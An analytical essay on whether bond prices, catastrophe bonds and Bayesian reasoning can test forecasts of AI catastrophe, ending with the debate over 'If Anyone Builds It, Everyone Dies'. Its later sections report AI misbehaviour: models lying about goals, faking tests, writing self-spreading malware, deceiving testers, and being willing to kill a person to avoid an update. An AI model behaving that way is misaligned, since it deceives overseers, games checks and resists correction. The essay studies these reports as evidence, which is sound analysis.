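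Even on the simple theory, a rise in interest rates would not show whether investors feared catastrophe or hoped for faster growth. The bet in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* has the same ambiguity. Karnofsky expects AI to transform the world economy but is undecided about whether for good or ill, and he wins $5,000 if the change by the end of 2044 is dramatic enough in either direction. Share prices do not clearly distinguish the two outcomes either. Extinction would make shares worthless, but faster growth has an uncertain effect on them, because the higher interest rates it brings reduce the present value of future profits. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the S&P 500 or the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around the model releases.

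### Can a trader profit from foreseeing extinction?

Someone who foresaw the 1976 devaluation of the Mexican peso could sell pesos in advance and profit when the currency fell. A trader who foresees human extinction has to profit before it happens, because nobody would be alive to collect afterward.

A trader who expects catastrophe can sell long-term bonds short, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later. Suppose the trader expects a 3 percent chance of extinction each year and nobody else has noticed the risk. If other investors come to agree and the 30-year real yield rises from 2.75 to 5.75 percent, a 30-year bond that pays everything at maturity loses about 58 percent of its price, and the trader makes a large profit. But the trader makes nothing if other investors remain unconcerned until extinction, even if the forecast was accurate. The trader profits by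 correctly predicting what other investors will come to fear, much as reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for correctly predicting another team's forecast.

People can also bet on an AI catastrophe by borrowing and spending. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. His point has some force against the boldest forecasts. A 90 percent chance of extinction within five years means a risk of about 37 percent a year, and a person who believed this and cared only about their own spending should borrow at almost any rate a bank would offer. But a 20 percent chance over ten years means a risk of only 2.2 percent a year, which is less than the interest rate on most personal loans. People who want to prevent the disaster also have reason to keep their money for the futures in which it might still help.

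Prices also depend on how many investors hold a view. If investors with 5 percent of the wealth expected a 3 percent hazard, the rest expected none, and prices reflected the wealth-weighted average of their views, the real rate would rise by about 0.15 points. In their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that low rates mean either that transformative AI is a long way off or that markets are badly mistaken about it. In the case of extinction, low rates could also mean that traders have never worked out the risk because knowing it wouldn't make them richer.

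### Disasters that leave markets standing

An AI disaster that killed thousands or cost hundreds of billions of dollars would leave courts, insurers and investors in place, so a contract covering it could pay out. Catastrophe bonds already provide this kind of cover for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors place money with a trustee and receive a safe interest rate i plus an extra amount s. If the disaster defined in the contract happens, their money goes to whoever bought the protection. Investors who could lose everything within a year break even with the safe rate when the chance of the disaster is s/(1 + i + s). With i at 4 percent and s at 6 percent, that chance is 5.5 percent.

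The true probability is probably lower, because investors want a premium for bearing the risk, especially if the disaster would hurt their other investments at the same time. If half of s is this premium, the implied chance is 2.8 percent. The same premium makes it harder to test peso explanations with currency options. Because of the premium, the price of a catastrophe bond will tend to imply too high a risk of the disaster it covers, whereas ordinary bond prices can fail to reflect a risk of extinction at all.

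Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds for AI risks too extreme for ordinary insurance, and hope the cost would push laboratories towards stricter safety standards. Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, propose a similar scheme for current systems, where the yield would rise with the expected harm and with how unpredictably a system behaves. They deliberately exclude existential threats.

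The event that would trigger an AI catastrophe bond is hard to define. A hurricane bond can refer to a measured wind speed, but a reader of Reti and Weil's proposal at AI Frontiers asked how a contract would establish which damage AI had caused, or whether an AI controlled money held in a person's name. A bond that paid for any large enough loss, whatever the cause, would avoid these disputes, but its price would be of little use for judging the risk from AI in particular.

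The closest existing market is in catastrophe bonds for cyberattacks. It has shown little sign of alarm, but it is thin, so this is weak evidence. Willard (2026), in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*, reported in July that the investment manager Man Group thought the structure of existing bonds would withstand the turbulence after Anthropic's Claude Mythos unsettled the cyber sector. By September, issuers had sold no new cyber bonds of the main type that year. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, attributed this to conditions in the wider insurance market and treated AI as a factor for the future.

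Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some ordinary insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies, while specialists and start-ups move in to cover it. An insurer may exclude AI without expecting disaster. The think tank CSIS argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers lack the data on how often losses happen and how large they are, which they need to set any price. It wants the government to backstop the largest losses.

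Even with well-informed insurers, the amount companies would pay for cover would not reflect the full risk. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. It has no financial reason to buy cover for the other 95 percent. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, therefore proposes requiring developers to join a government scheme with risk-based fees. But the risk estimates would come from surveys of experts, including the developers. This may be a sensible way to set fees, but it means the fees can't serve as an independent check on what experts believe.

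A set of bonds that paid out at losses of $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion would be more informative, because their prices would show how quickly investors thought the risk fell as disasters got larger. Extrapolating from those prices to the risk of extinction would mean assuming that the largest disasters have the same causes as smaller ones, and the tsunami at Fukushima showed that this assumption is unsafe.

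### How much a calm market should count

Calm bond markets are fairly good evidence against explosive growth in the next few years. Traders who foresaw such growth would still be alive to profit from their bets, and under most of the models the effect on interest rates would be too large to miss. Calm markets are also indirect evidence against catastrophe within those years, because many people who expect a catastrophe soon also expect AI powerful enough to transform the economy by then.

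The market offers much less evidence about whether such AI would be deadly. Suppose a reader gives a 20 percent chance that AI carries a high risk of extinction in the coming decades, and thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the bond market would be calm if the risk were low. If traders have so little to gain from noticing a high risk that the market would still be calm 90 percent of the time, a calm market should lower the reader's estimate only from 20 percent to 19. If the market would be calm only half the time under a high risk, the estimate should fall to about 12 percent. Anyone who prefers the lower figure needs evidence that bond markets respond to dangers nobody can profit from predicting.

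Pessimists who reject calm markets as evidence for this reason should also reject rising rates as evidence. Long-term rates have already risen by at least three percentage points since the worst of the pandemic, and Halperin thinks this is probably because central banks have been fighting inflation.

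## How economists tested peso explanations

Economists can explain almost any odd price by supposing that investors fear a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Suppose shares earn 6 percentage points a year more than theory says they should. A 12 percent yearly chance of losing half the investment would account for the gap. So would a 1.2 percent chance if investors valued an extra dollar ten times as much during the disaster, because many of them would have lost their jobs and savings, or a 0.12 percent chance if they valued it a hundred times as much.

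An economist who is free to choose a disaster's probability, the size of the loss and the value of money during the disaster can fit any single price. People who defend forecasts about AI often have the same freedom. Economists have tried to limit this freedom with four kinds of check, each of which uses evidence other than the price they want to explain.

### Insurance prices

In the carry trade, an investor borrows in a currency with a low interest rate and lends in one with a high rate. From 1976 to mid-2009, an investor who spread this bet equally over up to 20 currencies earned an average of 4.8 percent a year on the amount bet, with about a third of the volatility of American shares. The usual measures of risk do not explain the profit. The peso explanation is that traders were being paid to bear the risk of a rare event that didn't happen in those years.

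Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2011), in *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?*, tested this with currency options, which limit losses by letting the holder buy or sell a currency at a fixed price. Using six currencies against the dollar from February 1987 to April 2009, they found that the ordinary carry trade earned 2.96 percent a year, compared with 1.58 percent when protected with options.

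Let p be the monthly chance of the feared event, and M the value of an extra dollar during it compared with ordinary times. Leaving aside ordinary risks, traders have no reason to change their bets when

(1 − p) × average gain in other months = p × M × loss in the event.

Both equations contain the same p and M, so dividing one by the other removes them. The ratio of the two losses therefore equals the ratio of the two gains. The ordinary trade gained 0.25 percent a month and the protected one 0.13 percent, so the ordinary trade should lose about twice as much in the event. The options limited the protected trade's loss to about 1.05 percent of the bet on average. That implies a loss of about 2 percent on the ordinary trade, or 2.2 percent once Burnside and colleagues adjust for ordinary risks. The 20-currency bet had already lost far more, 8.9 percent, in its worst month, so the missing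 event can't be mainly a currency crash larger than any seen before.

A loss of 2.2 percent can justify the profits only if it comes at a terrible time. If the event has a 1.7 percent chance of happening each year, there was a 68 percent chance of seeing none in the 268 months of data, and M has to be about 93. Even if the event were so likely that the chance of seeing none was only 5 percent, M would still be about 12. Burnside and colleagues concluded that the feared event is marked more by the very high value investors place on money than by large losses on the carry trade.

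They also admitted that their method can always produce some loss and some M that fit the profits. To check whether 93 was plausible, they repeated the exercise with American shares. Buying protection turned an average gain of 6.87 percent a year into a loss of 4.79 percent. This implied that shares would fall by about 19 percent if the event happened, and that M was about 68.

The two estimates of M are not significantly different, which supports the peso explanation because the method did not guarantee that they would agree. But the first estimate has a standard error of 47.5, so almost any second estimate up to about 190 would have been statistically consistent with it.

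Burnside and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in the first version of the study, from June 2008. They found no statistically significant difference between the profits of the protected and unprotected trades, and argued that a peso problem could not be a major cause of those profits. They were testing the idea that traders feared very large losses, and the evidence gave it little support. In the later version, they rescued the peso explanation by changing what traders were supposed to fear. This change is legitimate if someone then tests the new explanation against other data, as they did with shares, but someone making excuses for a failed explanation could change it in the same way.

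### Wider samples

The 1.7 percent is close to what economists find when they count disasters in many countries. Barro (2006) did this in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* to explain the equity premium, the extra return investors earn on shares over safe government bills. The premium has averaged about 7 percentage points a year in the large rich economies, while a standard model without disasters predicts about 0.16 points.

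Thomas Rietz had proposed in 1988 that investors were allowing for another Great Depression or worse. Most economists were unconvinced because they thought the disasters would have to be implausibly large and frequent. Barro used historical data to measure the size and frequency of disasters instead of assuming them. He found 60 falls of at least 15 percent in output per person in 35 countries over the twentieth century, excluding five that followed the end of a war. Dividing 60 by 3,500 country-years gives 1.7 percent a year. The falls ranged from 15 to 64 percent and averaged 29 percent.

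To turn these into a premium, Barro needed a measure of risk aversion, γ, which economists usually put between 2 and 5. If consumption falls by a share b, an extra dollar becomes (1 − b)^−γ times as valuable. With γ at 4, a fall of 29 percent makes it about 4 times as valuable, and a fall of 64 percent about 60 times. His formula for the premium can be written as

γσ² + p(1 − q) × the average of b[(1 − b)^−γ − 1],

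where σ is the ordinary yearly variation in growth (2 percent), p is the yearly chance of disaster, and q is the chance that a disaster also wipes out part of the value of government bills (40 percent). With γ at 4 and his 60 disasters, this gives about 3.6 points. That is only half the observed premium, but more than twenty times what the model predicts without disasters.

The 60 cases give a less certain estimate than their number suggests, because World War I, the Depression and World War II account for 47 of them. If the 60 were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly chance would run from 1.3 to 2.2 percent. Barro points out that one could instead count three worldwide shocks in a century, which would widen the interval to about 0.6 to 9 percent.

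The premium also depends heavily on one event, World War II, which accounts for the ten worst contractions. Without them, the formula gives a premium of only about 0.7 points. The sample also leaves out countries with large gaps in their records, such as Russia, and these may include some of the worst cases.

Barro and Ursua (2011), in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, extended the data to 28 countries for consumption and 40 for output, and could still match the average equity premium with reasonable risk aversion. Adding countries helps measure how severe disasters are, but the larger sample still includes only two world wars.

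### The chance of the quiet record itself

Ghosh and Julliard (2012) used data to examine how likely the United States was to have the history it had if disasters explain the equity premium. Their answer to the question in their title, *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, begins "Probably not."

One test used American data from 1929 to 2009, replaced the Depression with 58 disasters recorded in 25 countries, and varied how often disasters occurred. To explain the equity premium, a disaster had to begin every 10.4 years if risk aversion was 10, the most that economists usually consider reasonable, and every 6.6 years if it was 4. Barro's rate implies a disaster about every 59 years.

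Almost all of this difference comes from how long each disaster is assumed to last. Barro treated a fall spread over several years as a single drop, while Ghosh and Julliard spread it over the years it actually took. If consumption and shares both fall by half in one year, and γ is 4, an extra dollar becomes 16 times as valuable just as shareholders lose half their money. If the same fall takes four years, each year brings a fall of 16 percent and makes an extra dollar only twice as valuable as the year before. Multiplying each year's loss by that year's rise in the value of a dollar, and adding up the years, gives 8 for the sudden disaster and about 1.3 for the slow one. When Ghosh and Julliard assumed that every disaster happened within one year, they got Barro's result.

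They then worked out which probabilities would make the premium reasonable. They gave the bad years in the historical record more weight and the good years less, changing the weights as little as possible, until a risk aversion of 10 was enough to explain the premium. From these reweighted years they drew 10,000 alternative histories, each as long as the real one. The unexplained part of the premium was 5.9 points a year in the real data, and it was that large in only about 2 percent of the alternative histories. They wrote that anyone who believes the disaster explanation should also believe "that the puzzle itself is a rare event."

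A 2 percent chance of the real history under the disaster explanation doesn't refute that explanation, because unlikely things happen and the history might be even less likely under every rival explanation. But if the history had a 50 percent chance under a rival, someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the probability of the disaster explanation at about 4 percent.

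One reply from defenders of the disaster explanation is Barro's earlier argument that a disaster's length may be secondary, since the outbreak of a war tells everyone at once that output will probably fall for years. Ghosh and Julliard tried to allow for declines that last for years by comparing share returns with consumption over eight years, the length of the longest disaster on record, but they still needed risk aversion of about 39. Ghosh and Julliard also cite Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa, who found it inappropriate to model disasters as lasting only one year, though two of the four had helped to build the disaster explanation.

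Another reply is that the chance of disaster changes over time. In models by Xavier Gabaix and Jessica Wachter, shares can fall because a disaster has become more likely, so investors face a risk even in years without one. Ghosh and Julliard answer that their method allows for a changing chance because it uses long-run averages, at least with the simple kind of risk aversion that Barro assumed. Wachter's investors have more complicated preferences. According to Ghosh and Julliard, this helps explain why share prices swing so much but makes little difference to the average premium.

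The most serious objection is that reweighting past years can't give any weight to a disaster worse than those on record. Ghosh and Julliard partly addressed this by replacing the American Depression with each of the 58 recorded disasters in turn, and in no case was risk aversion below 10 enough. But someone can always propose a worse disaster. If one far larger than any in the data had a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, there would be a 92 percent chance of 81 years without it. The explanation would then pass this check easily, but it would depend on an event that nobody has observed.

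### Reliance on what nobody can measure

John Campbell, a Harvard economist, called rare disasters "dark matter for economists" in a 2008 lecture, because economists infer them from their effects on prices without observing them directly. Chen, Dou and Kogan (2024) developed a numerical measure of this dark matter in *Measuring “Dark Matter” in Asset Pricing Models*.

They introduce the idea with a simple model in which a share is worth its future dividends, discounted at 3 percent a year. If dividends don't grow, the share should cost about 33 times its dividend. If they grow by 1 percent a year, it should cost about 50 times. Dividend growth varies by about 4 percentage points from year to year, so even if it averaged zero over a century, the true average could plausibly be about 0.8 points higher or lower. Growth rates in that range justify prices from about 26 to 46 times the dividend.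 An economist who finds shares trading at 45 times the dividend can therefore say that investors expect growth of almost 0.8 percent, which is consistent with the dividend record.

The dark matter measure compares the precision of two estimates of such a hidden quantity. The first uses only direct evidence, here the dividends. The second also uses prices, and assumes that the model linking them to dividends is correct. If adding prices makes the estimate far more precise, most of the apparent knowledge comes from the model. Because precision improves with more data, the measure shows roughly how many times as much direct evidence an economist would need to reach the same precision without prices.

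Chen and colleagues applied this to a disaster model similar to Barro's, using American data from 1929 to 2011. All four versions in the table match the average equity premium, and tests using the consumption data don't reject any of them at the usual 5 percent level.

| Risk aversion | Yearly chance of disaster | Average fall in consumption | Dark matter measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31% | 29% | 17,800 |
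| 24 | 0.07% | 10% | 560 |
| 3 | 3.96% | 23% | 74 |
| 24 | 1.81% | 7% | 1.5 |

An economist using only consumption data would need about one and a half million years of it to estimate the disasters in the top row as precisely as the model does with the help of prices. For the bottom row, the economist would need only about 50% more data than already exists, but that row assumes that people are far more afraid of risk than most economists think plausible.

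A model with a large measure is hard to refute. In the dividend example the measure is 84, and even if the model's average price were wrong by six standard errors, the best test would detect the mistake only about one time in ten. Such a model also tends to fit old data better than new. When Chen and colleagues simulated a change in the share premium halfway through a century, a disaster model fitted to the first half did worse in the second, and the decline was greater for the version with a measure of 17,800 than for the one with 74.

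They also examined a model like Wachter's, in which the chance of disaster rises and falls. One version had a measure of about 1,500, while another, in which changes in the chance faded faster, had a measure of 81 and matched prices about as well. When they treated risk aversion as known instead of estimating it, the figures rose to about 446,000 and 4,700. So letting the chance of disaster vary may answer Ghosh and Julliard, but it can make the explanation depend on how long changes in that chance last, which is even harder to observe.

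A model with a large measure can still be true, in which case we can learn from prices what we can't learn from the historical record. Chen and colleagues also warn against using the measure to rank different kinds of model, because adding unknown quantities can lower it artificially. The measure is a way to compare versions of the same model and find which assumption most needs better evidence.

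### The same checks for AI

**Does protection against the event cost as much as it would if the claim were true?** There are almost no data on this, because AI catastrophe bonds have only been proposed. If a market develops, protection could be expensive because investors would badly need the money in a disaster, as in the carry trade, rather than because they think a disaster is likely.

**How often has the event happened in comparable places?** Data are missing here too, and comparing countries would not help much because a few companies supply the leading models everywhere. A fault in one model could affect many countries at once, as the world wars did, so counting each country separately would exaggerate the evidence.

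One way to check a claim is to estimate how probable the record so far would be if the claim were true. People can already do this for AI, because it requires only that a forecaster give a hazard rate for years that have already passed, without a market or a second world for comparison. Many of the best-known forecasts don't include such a rate.

**How much of the estimate depends on quantities nobody can measure yet?** No one can calculate a dark matter measure for AI catastrophe, because there is no agreed model and no prices to combine with it, but a rough version is possible. Suppose someone multiplies a 90 percent chance of powerful AI this century by the chance that it would try to take control and the chance that it would succeed. If the evidence allows each of the last two to be anywhere from 1 to 90 percent, the product can be anything from about 0.01 to 73 percent. A forecaster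 who picks one number from that range, high or low, is relying mostly on assumptions and should say what observation would narrow the range.

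## Whether predictions of AI doom can be tested

An economist can keep data from contradicting a disaster model by making the model depend on quantities nobody can measure. Critics of AI doom predictions make the stronger complaint that nothing existing AI systems do, good or bad, could count against the best-known argument for doom.

That argument comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, it will pursue aims nobody intended and kill everyone as a side effect.

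### The charge

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) compare this argument to theology in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a commercial interest in the dispute because they run an AI company, Mechanize, while Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell and reputations to protect.

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes predictions about a future superintelligence but none about the systems that come before it. When existing systems behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares say this reveals little about the systems' real motives. When events surprise them, as the arrival of capable and friendly language models did, they say their theory was compatible with those events all along. Barnett and colleagues accept that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, but they want the theory to predict something people can check sooner.

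Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the book's online supplement, that an AI's insistence that it is friendly is "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because developers trained it until it said so. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could dismiss a person's good behaviour in the same way. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

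The comparison with a coworker is only half right. We trust a coworker not to poison us mainly because we know a lot about people, very few of whom poison their colleagues. We have no such knowledge of superhuman AI. Developers also reward chatbots for sounding friendly. If a chatbot with good motives has a 99 percent chance of sounding friendly and one with bad motives has a 95 percent chance, friendly words should hardly change our estimate of its motives. But Barnett and colleagues are right that listing possible hostile motives doesn't show that any of them is likely.

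### The gap between "before" and "after"

Yudkowsky and Soares have a more general reason to distrust tests on current systems. They distinguish the period "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, from the period "after", when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that engineers can test their methods only before, but the methods have to work after, on the first attempt.

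They compare this to deciding whether to make a coworker called Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make him the mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But Bob would know the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the real job, so his restraint would show little about what he would do with an army.

Yudkowsky and Soares also answer people who call this unscientific, in a passage of the supplement that a reader copied into the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. They suggest that these people talk to the designers of space probes, who can't test a probe in the conditions that matter either. These engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, but only with robust tools and strong theories, which Yudkowsky and Soares think AI research lacks. Researchers could try to read an AI's mind, or fool it into believing it could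 take over, but any conclusion about a superintelligence would still depend on an untested theory of how the AI's mind would change as it grew more capable.

Weaker tests can still provide evidence about AI doom, even though nobody can safely run the decisive test. Engineers test a space probe's parts in vacuum chambers before launch. If a part's failure would lower their confidence in the probe, then a pass must raise it a little.

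Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is sharp. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can see problems and correct them. In the *Non-review* discussion, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, says that if developers fail to align AI, he expects a series of increasingly large failures well before any extinction. He thinks AI systems are very unlikely to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

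Defenders of the book answer that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap. They argue that some AI will eventually be the first to have a good chance of taking over, and that earlier systems will have had much less reason to try.

Barak asked participants what evidence from current AI would change their minds. One wanted almost no failures on today's safety tests, including no lying in a model's written reasoning and no deleting of users' whole codebases. That would make the companies' plans look more plausible, though it probably wouldn't change the participant's overall view. Another expected observed misbehaviour to fall to zero by default, because models will get better at recognising tests. A spotless record would therefore somewhat reassure the first participant but match the second's prediction. Each view may be testable, but anyone who treats the two participants as a single camp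 can count any result as support for it. A fair test needs probabilities that one person has written down in advance.

### What the six kinds of behaviour support

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence from existing systems. They list six kinds of behaviour:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models were willing, or acted as if they were willing, to kill a person to avoid an update.
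- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests.
- Grok, a model from the company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots have fed some users' delusions, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold them responsible for cases of psychosis and suicide.

They say this is what one would expect if AI systems had "alien drives" that usually happen to produce helpful behaviour, not if it were easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all recognisably human, and that such behaviour is rare. They conclude that the list supports a theory of "human drives" instead.

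*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by S.K., defends the alien theory with two examples. Grok called itself MechaHitler after xAI had apparently told it only not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support well. Hardly any human would respond to that instruction in this way. S.K. also mentions an obsession with spirals, which appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and some Claude models and has no obvious human counterpart.

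*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* supports the other side by arguing that current models plausibly acquire human-like concepts of honesty and harm early in training, because they first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that understanding a concept is different from caring about it. They point out that ChatGPT can explain why it is wrong to encourage a psychotic person's delusions, yet encourages them anyway.

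The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a claim gains much support from passing a test only if the test is severe, meaning that it would probably have exposed the claim's faults if there were any. Collecting examples of bad behaviour is not a severe test of the theory that AIs have alien drives, because the examples would be easy to find even if the theory were false. If chatbots misbehaved badly in one conversation in a million for ordinary reasons, and people had a billion conversations with them each day, there would be a thousand new examples every day.

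The list is better evidence against the view that developers can already make AI reliably nice. The result with nine models out of ten is the most informative item because it is a rate rather than an anecdote, although the scenario was artificial.

AI systems with human drives would not be very reassuring. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that a single superintelligent human would also be dangerous, since people have selfish aims. S.K. adds that if AI systems have human drives, making them safe may be as hard as it would have been to keep the Germans from embracing Nazism.

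Another commenter argued that MIRI deserves no credit for predicting this kind of misbehaviour, because researchers knew about it before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Anyone who had read about that experiment could have predicted that AI systems would exploit badly designed rewards. A correct prediction favours a theory only over rivals that gave the outcome a lower probability.

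### Theories that agree until the end

Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes reply that the charge of untestability applies equally to optimists. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist give the same probability to everything that could happen before superintelligence arrives. The likelihood ratio for any early observation is then 1, so no such observation changes the odds between their theories. It makes no sense to reject the pessimist's theory as false because nobody can test it yet, since the same reasoning would refute the optimist's theory too.

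One objection is that falsifiability, in its usual sense, is not symmetrical. When Irving Fisher's investors worried about the Indian rupee in 1899, a single fall would have disproved the claim that it would never fall, but no number of years without one could have disproved the claim that it would fall someday. A forecast of doom without a deadline can't be disproved by waiting either.

This contrast is weaker once we use probabilities, because each year without a catastrophe is slight evidence against any forecast that gave one some chance of happening that year. Optimists have a different problem, because the clearest refutation of their theory would be the catastrophe itself.

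Whether a theory is testable also depends on what we compare it with. An essay published by MIRI in 2007 implied that an AI could one day earn money, charm people and prove famous theorems. These predictions were more accurate than the view that machines would never be capable of much. But they don't help us choose between a pessimist and an optimist who both expected powerful AI. The essay also gave no dates, so if AI had still been unable to charm people in 2025, that wouldn't have counted against it.

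In 2026, two commenters on the essay by Barnett and colleagues tried to turn their disagreement about AI risk into a bet. They ended up discussing another end-of-the-world loan, in which the sceptic would pay $1,000 immediately and get back $2,000, adjusted for growth in share prices, if the world survived to the end of 2034. A bet on an earlier event to which they gave different probabilities would have been more useful.

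### Can someone predict the end but nothing before it?

Critics of MIRI often say that anyone who understands AI well enough to be nearly certain of doom should be able to predict something surprising before it happens. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next week. Someone who predicts that a nuclear war would kill billions can explain how one bomb would kill many thousands.

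Yudkowsky has replied that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. His defenders give the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict exactly when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Similarly, a chess player can be sure of losing to the best chess program without being able to predict its moves.

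These examples show that the pattern is possible, but in both cases the confident prediction comes from a theory that has passed earlier tests. Physicists trust the prediction about the atom because the same theory implies that about 500 of 1,000 such atoms will decay in the first minute, and they have checked predictions like that many times. Likewise, the chess program has already beaten strong players.

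Pessimists about AI can point to Leonardo da Vinci, who guessed that people would eventually fly because birds could, although his designs were wrong and he had no way to test the idea. This kind of argument can give good reason to think that superintelligence is possible and perhaps dangerous, but it gives much weaker support for near-certainty that everyone will die.

### Priors and the burden of proof

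If early evidence fits two theories equally well, a reader's view of them depends on how plausible each seemed beforehand. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. A reader who starts by giving the claim one chance in a thousand needs evidence that favours it by about 9,000 to 1 to become 90 percent confident in it, while a reader who starts at one in ten needs only 81 to 1.

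People disagree about the evidence partly because they start with different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who compares AI with earlier inventions, none of which has killed everyone, will start with a lower estimate than someone who compares it with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Neither comparison is obviously right.

Theoretical arguments can also change the starting point, and much of the debate about the book concerns one such argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say that evolution "trained" humans to spread their genes, yet humans invented birth control. They expect an AI's aims to drift from its training in a similar way once it has new options. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could act only through the genome, which contains none of what a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, adjusts every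 connection directly, so they expect it to control motives much more closely.

A commenter on the essay objected that although developers adjust every connection, they do so with a simple measure of error and a fixed rule for reducing it, both of which would easily fit into DNA. Access to all the connections gives developers fine control only if they know which changes produce which motives, and at present they mostly don't. But developers also choose the training data and can retrain a model when they dislike the result, which evolution could not do deliberately. The analogy with evolution therefore makes unintended aims plausible but not close to certain.

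The burden of proof also depends on what someone wants to conclude. Barnett has put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at less than 20 percent, and thinks the benefits are worth the risk. S.K. thinks that even a 20 percent chance of genocide would be a good reason not to build superintelligence. An argument against near-certain doom may still leave a risk that most people would find unacceptable, so critics can refute the claim in the book's title and still have to defend building superintelligence.

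### Good news has to count

If bad behaviour by an AI in a test would raise someone's belief in a theory of doom, good behaviour has to lower it for them to be treating the evidence fairly. Otherwise they expect the test, on average, to strengthen their belief, and should already believe the theory more strongly. Yudkowsky himself named this rule "conservation of expected evidence" in a 2007 essay, and it is the averaging rule that the Forecasting Research Institute used for its cruxes.

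Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that current training methods produce alien drives. They think a new model has an 80 percent chance of deceiving its testers if this theory is true and a 50 percent chance if it is false. The table compares someone who updates correctly with someone who counts deception as evidence for the theory but dismisses the absence of deception because the model might be hiding its motives.

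| Belief in alien drives | Updates correctly | Counts only bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% | 30% |
| After a deceptive model | 41% | 41% |
| After an honest model | 15% | 30% |
| Average expected before the test | 30% | 36% |
| After five deceptive and five honest models | 4% | 82% |

The last row treats the ten tests as independent. If five of the ten models are deceptive, the first person should become much less worried, because the theory predicted about eight and the alternative predicted about five. The second person becomes almost convinced of the theory from the same results. If this person really expects models to hide their motives, the 80 percent figure was too high. They should lower it, and each deceptive model should then alarm them less.

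Good behaviour may legitimately count for much less than bad behaviour. Suppose the chance that an AI will really attempt to seize power this year is 5 percent if the theory is true and 0.1 percent if it is false. For someone who starts out 30 percent confident in the theory, an attempt would raise that confidence to 96 percent, while a year without one would lower it only to 29 percent. The two changes still cancel out on average, because an attempt is so unlikely.

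Yudkowsky and Soares mostly follow this rule when they call language models "noisy sources of evidence", since noisy evidence is still evidence. Their claim that everyday helpfulness is "not in tension" with alien drives is weaker, because an observation can be compatible with a theory and still count against it. For example, if an AI with alien drives had a 90 percent chance of being helpful in daily use, and one with good values had a 99 percent chance, seeing a helpful AI should lower the odds of alien drives by about a tenth.

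*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* warns against assuming that an AI which acts nice 95 percent of the time is 95 percent nice. The warning is fair, but the nice behaviour should still count as some evidence. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* argues that the mechanism behind the nice behaviour is what matters. If so, research that explains how a model produces that behaviour could be much stronger evidence than many more polite conversations, and anyone who makes this argument should be willing to say which findings would reassure them.

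Optimists can also make the mistake of counting opposite results as evidence for their view. Barnett and colleagues argue that developers make AI safer by releasing models and fixing the problems they notice. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its deception, someone who shares their view could say that this process had worked. If the tests had found no deception, the same person could have said that earlier fixes had worked. The two results can't both be evidence that the process works. Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models had become "dramatically more controllable" from GPT-1 to GPT-5, so a later model that deceived people more than its predecessors should make their view somewhat less likely.

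### When a revision is an evasion

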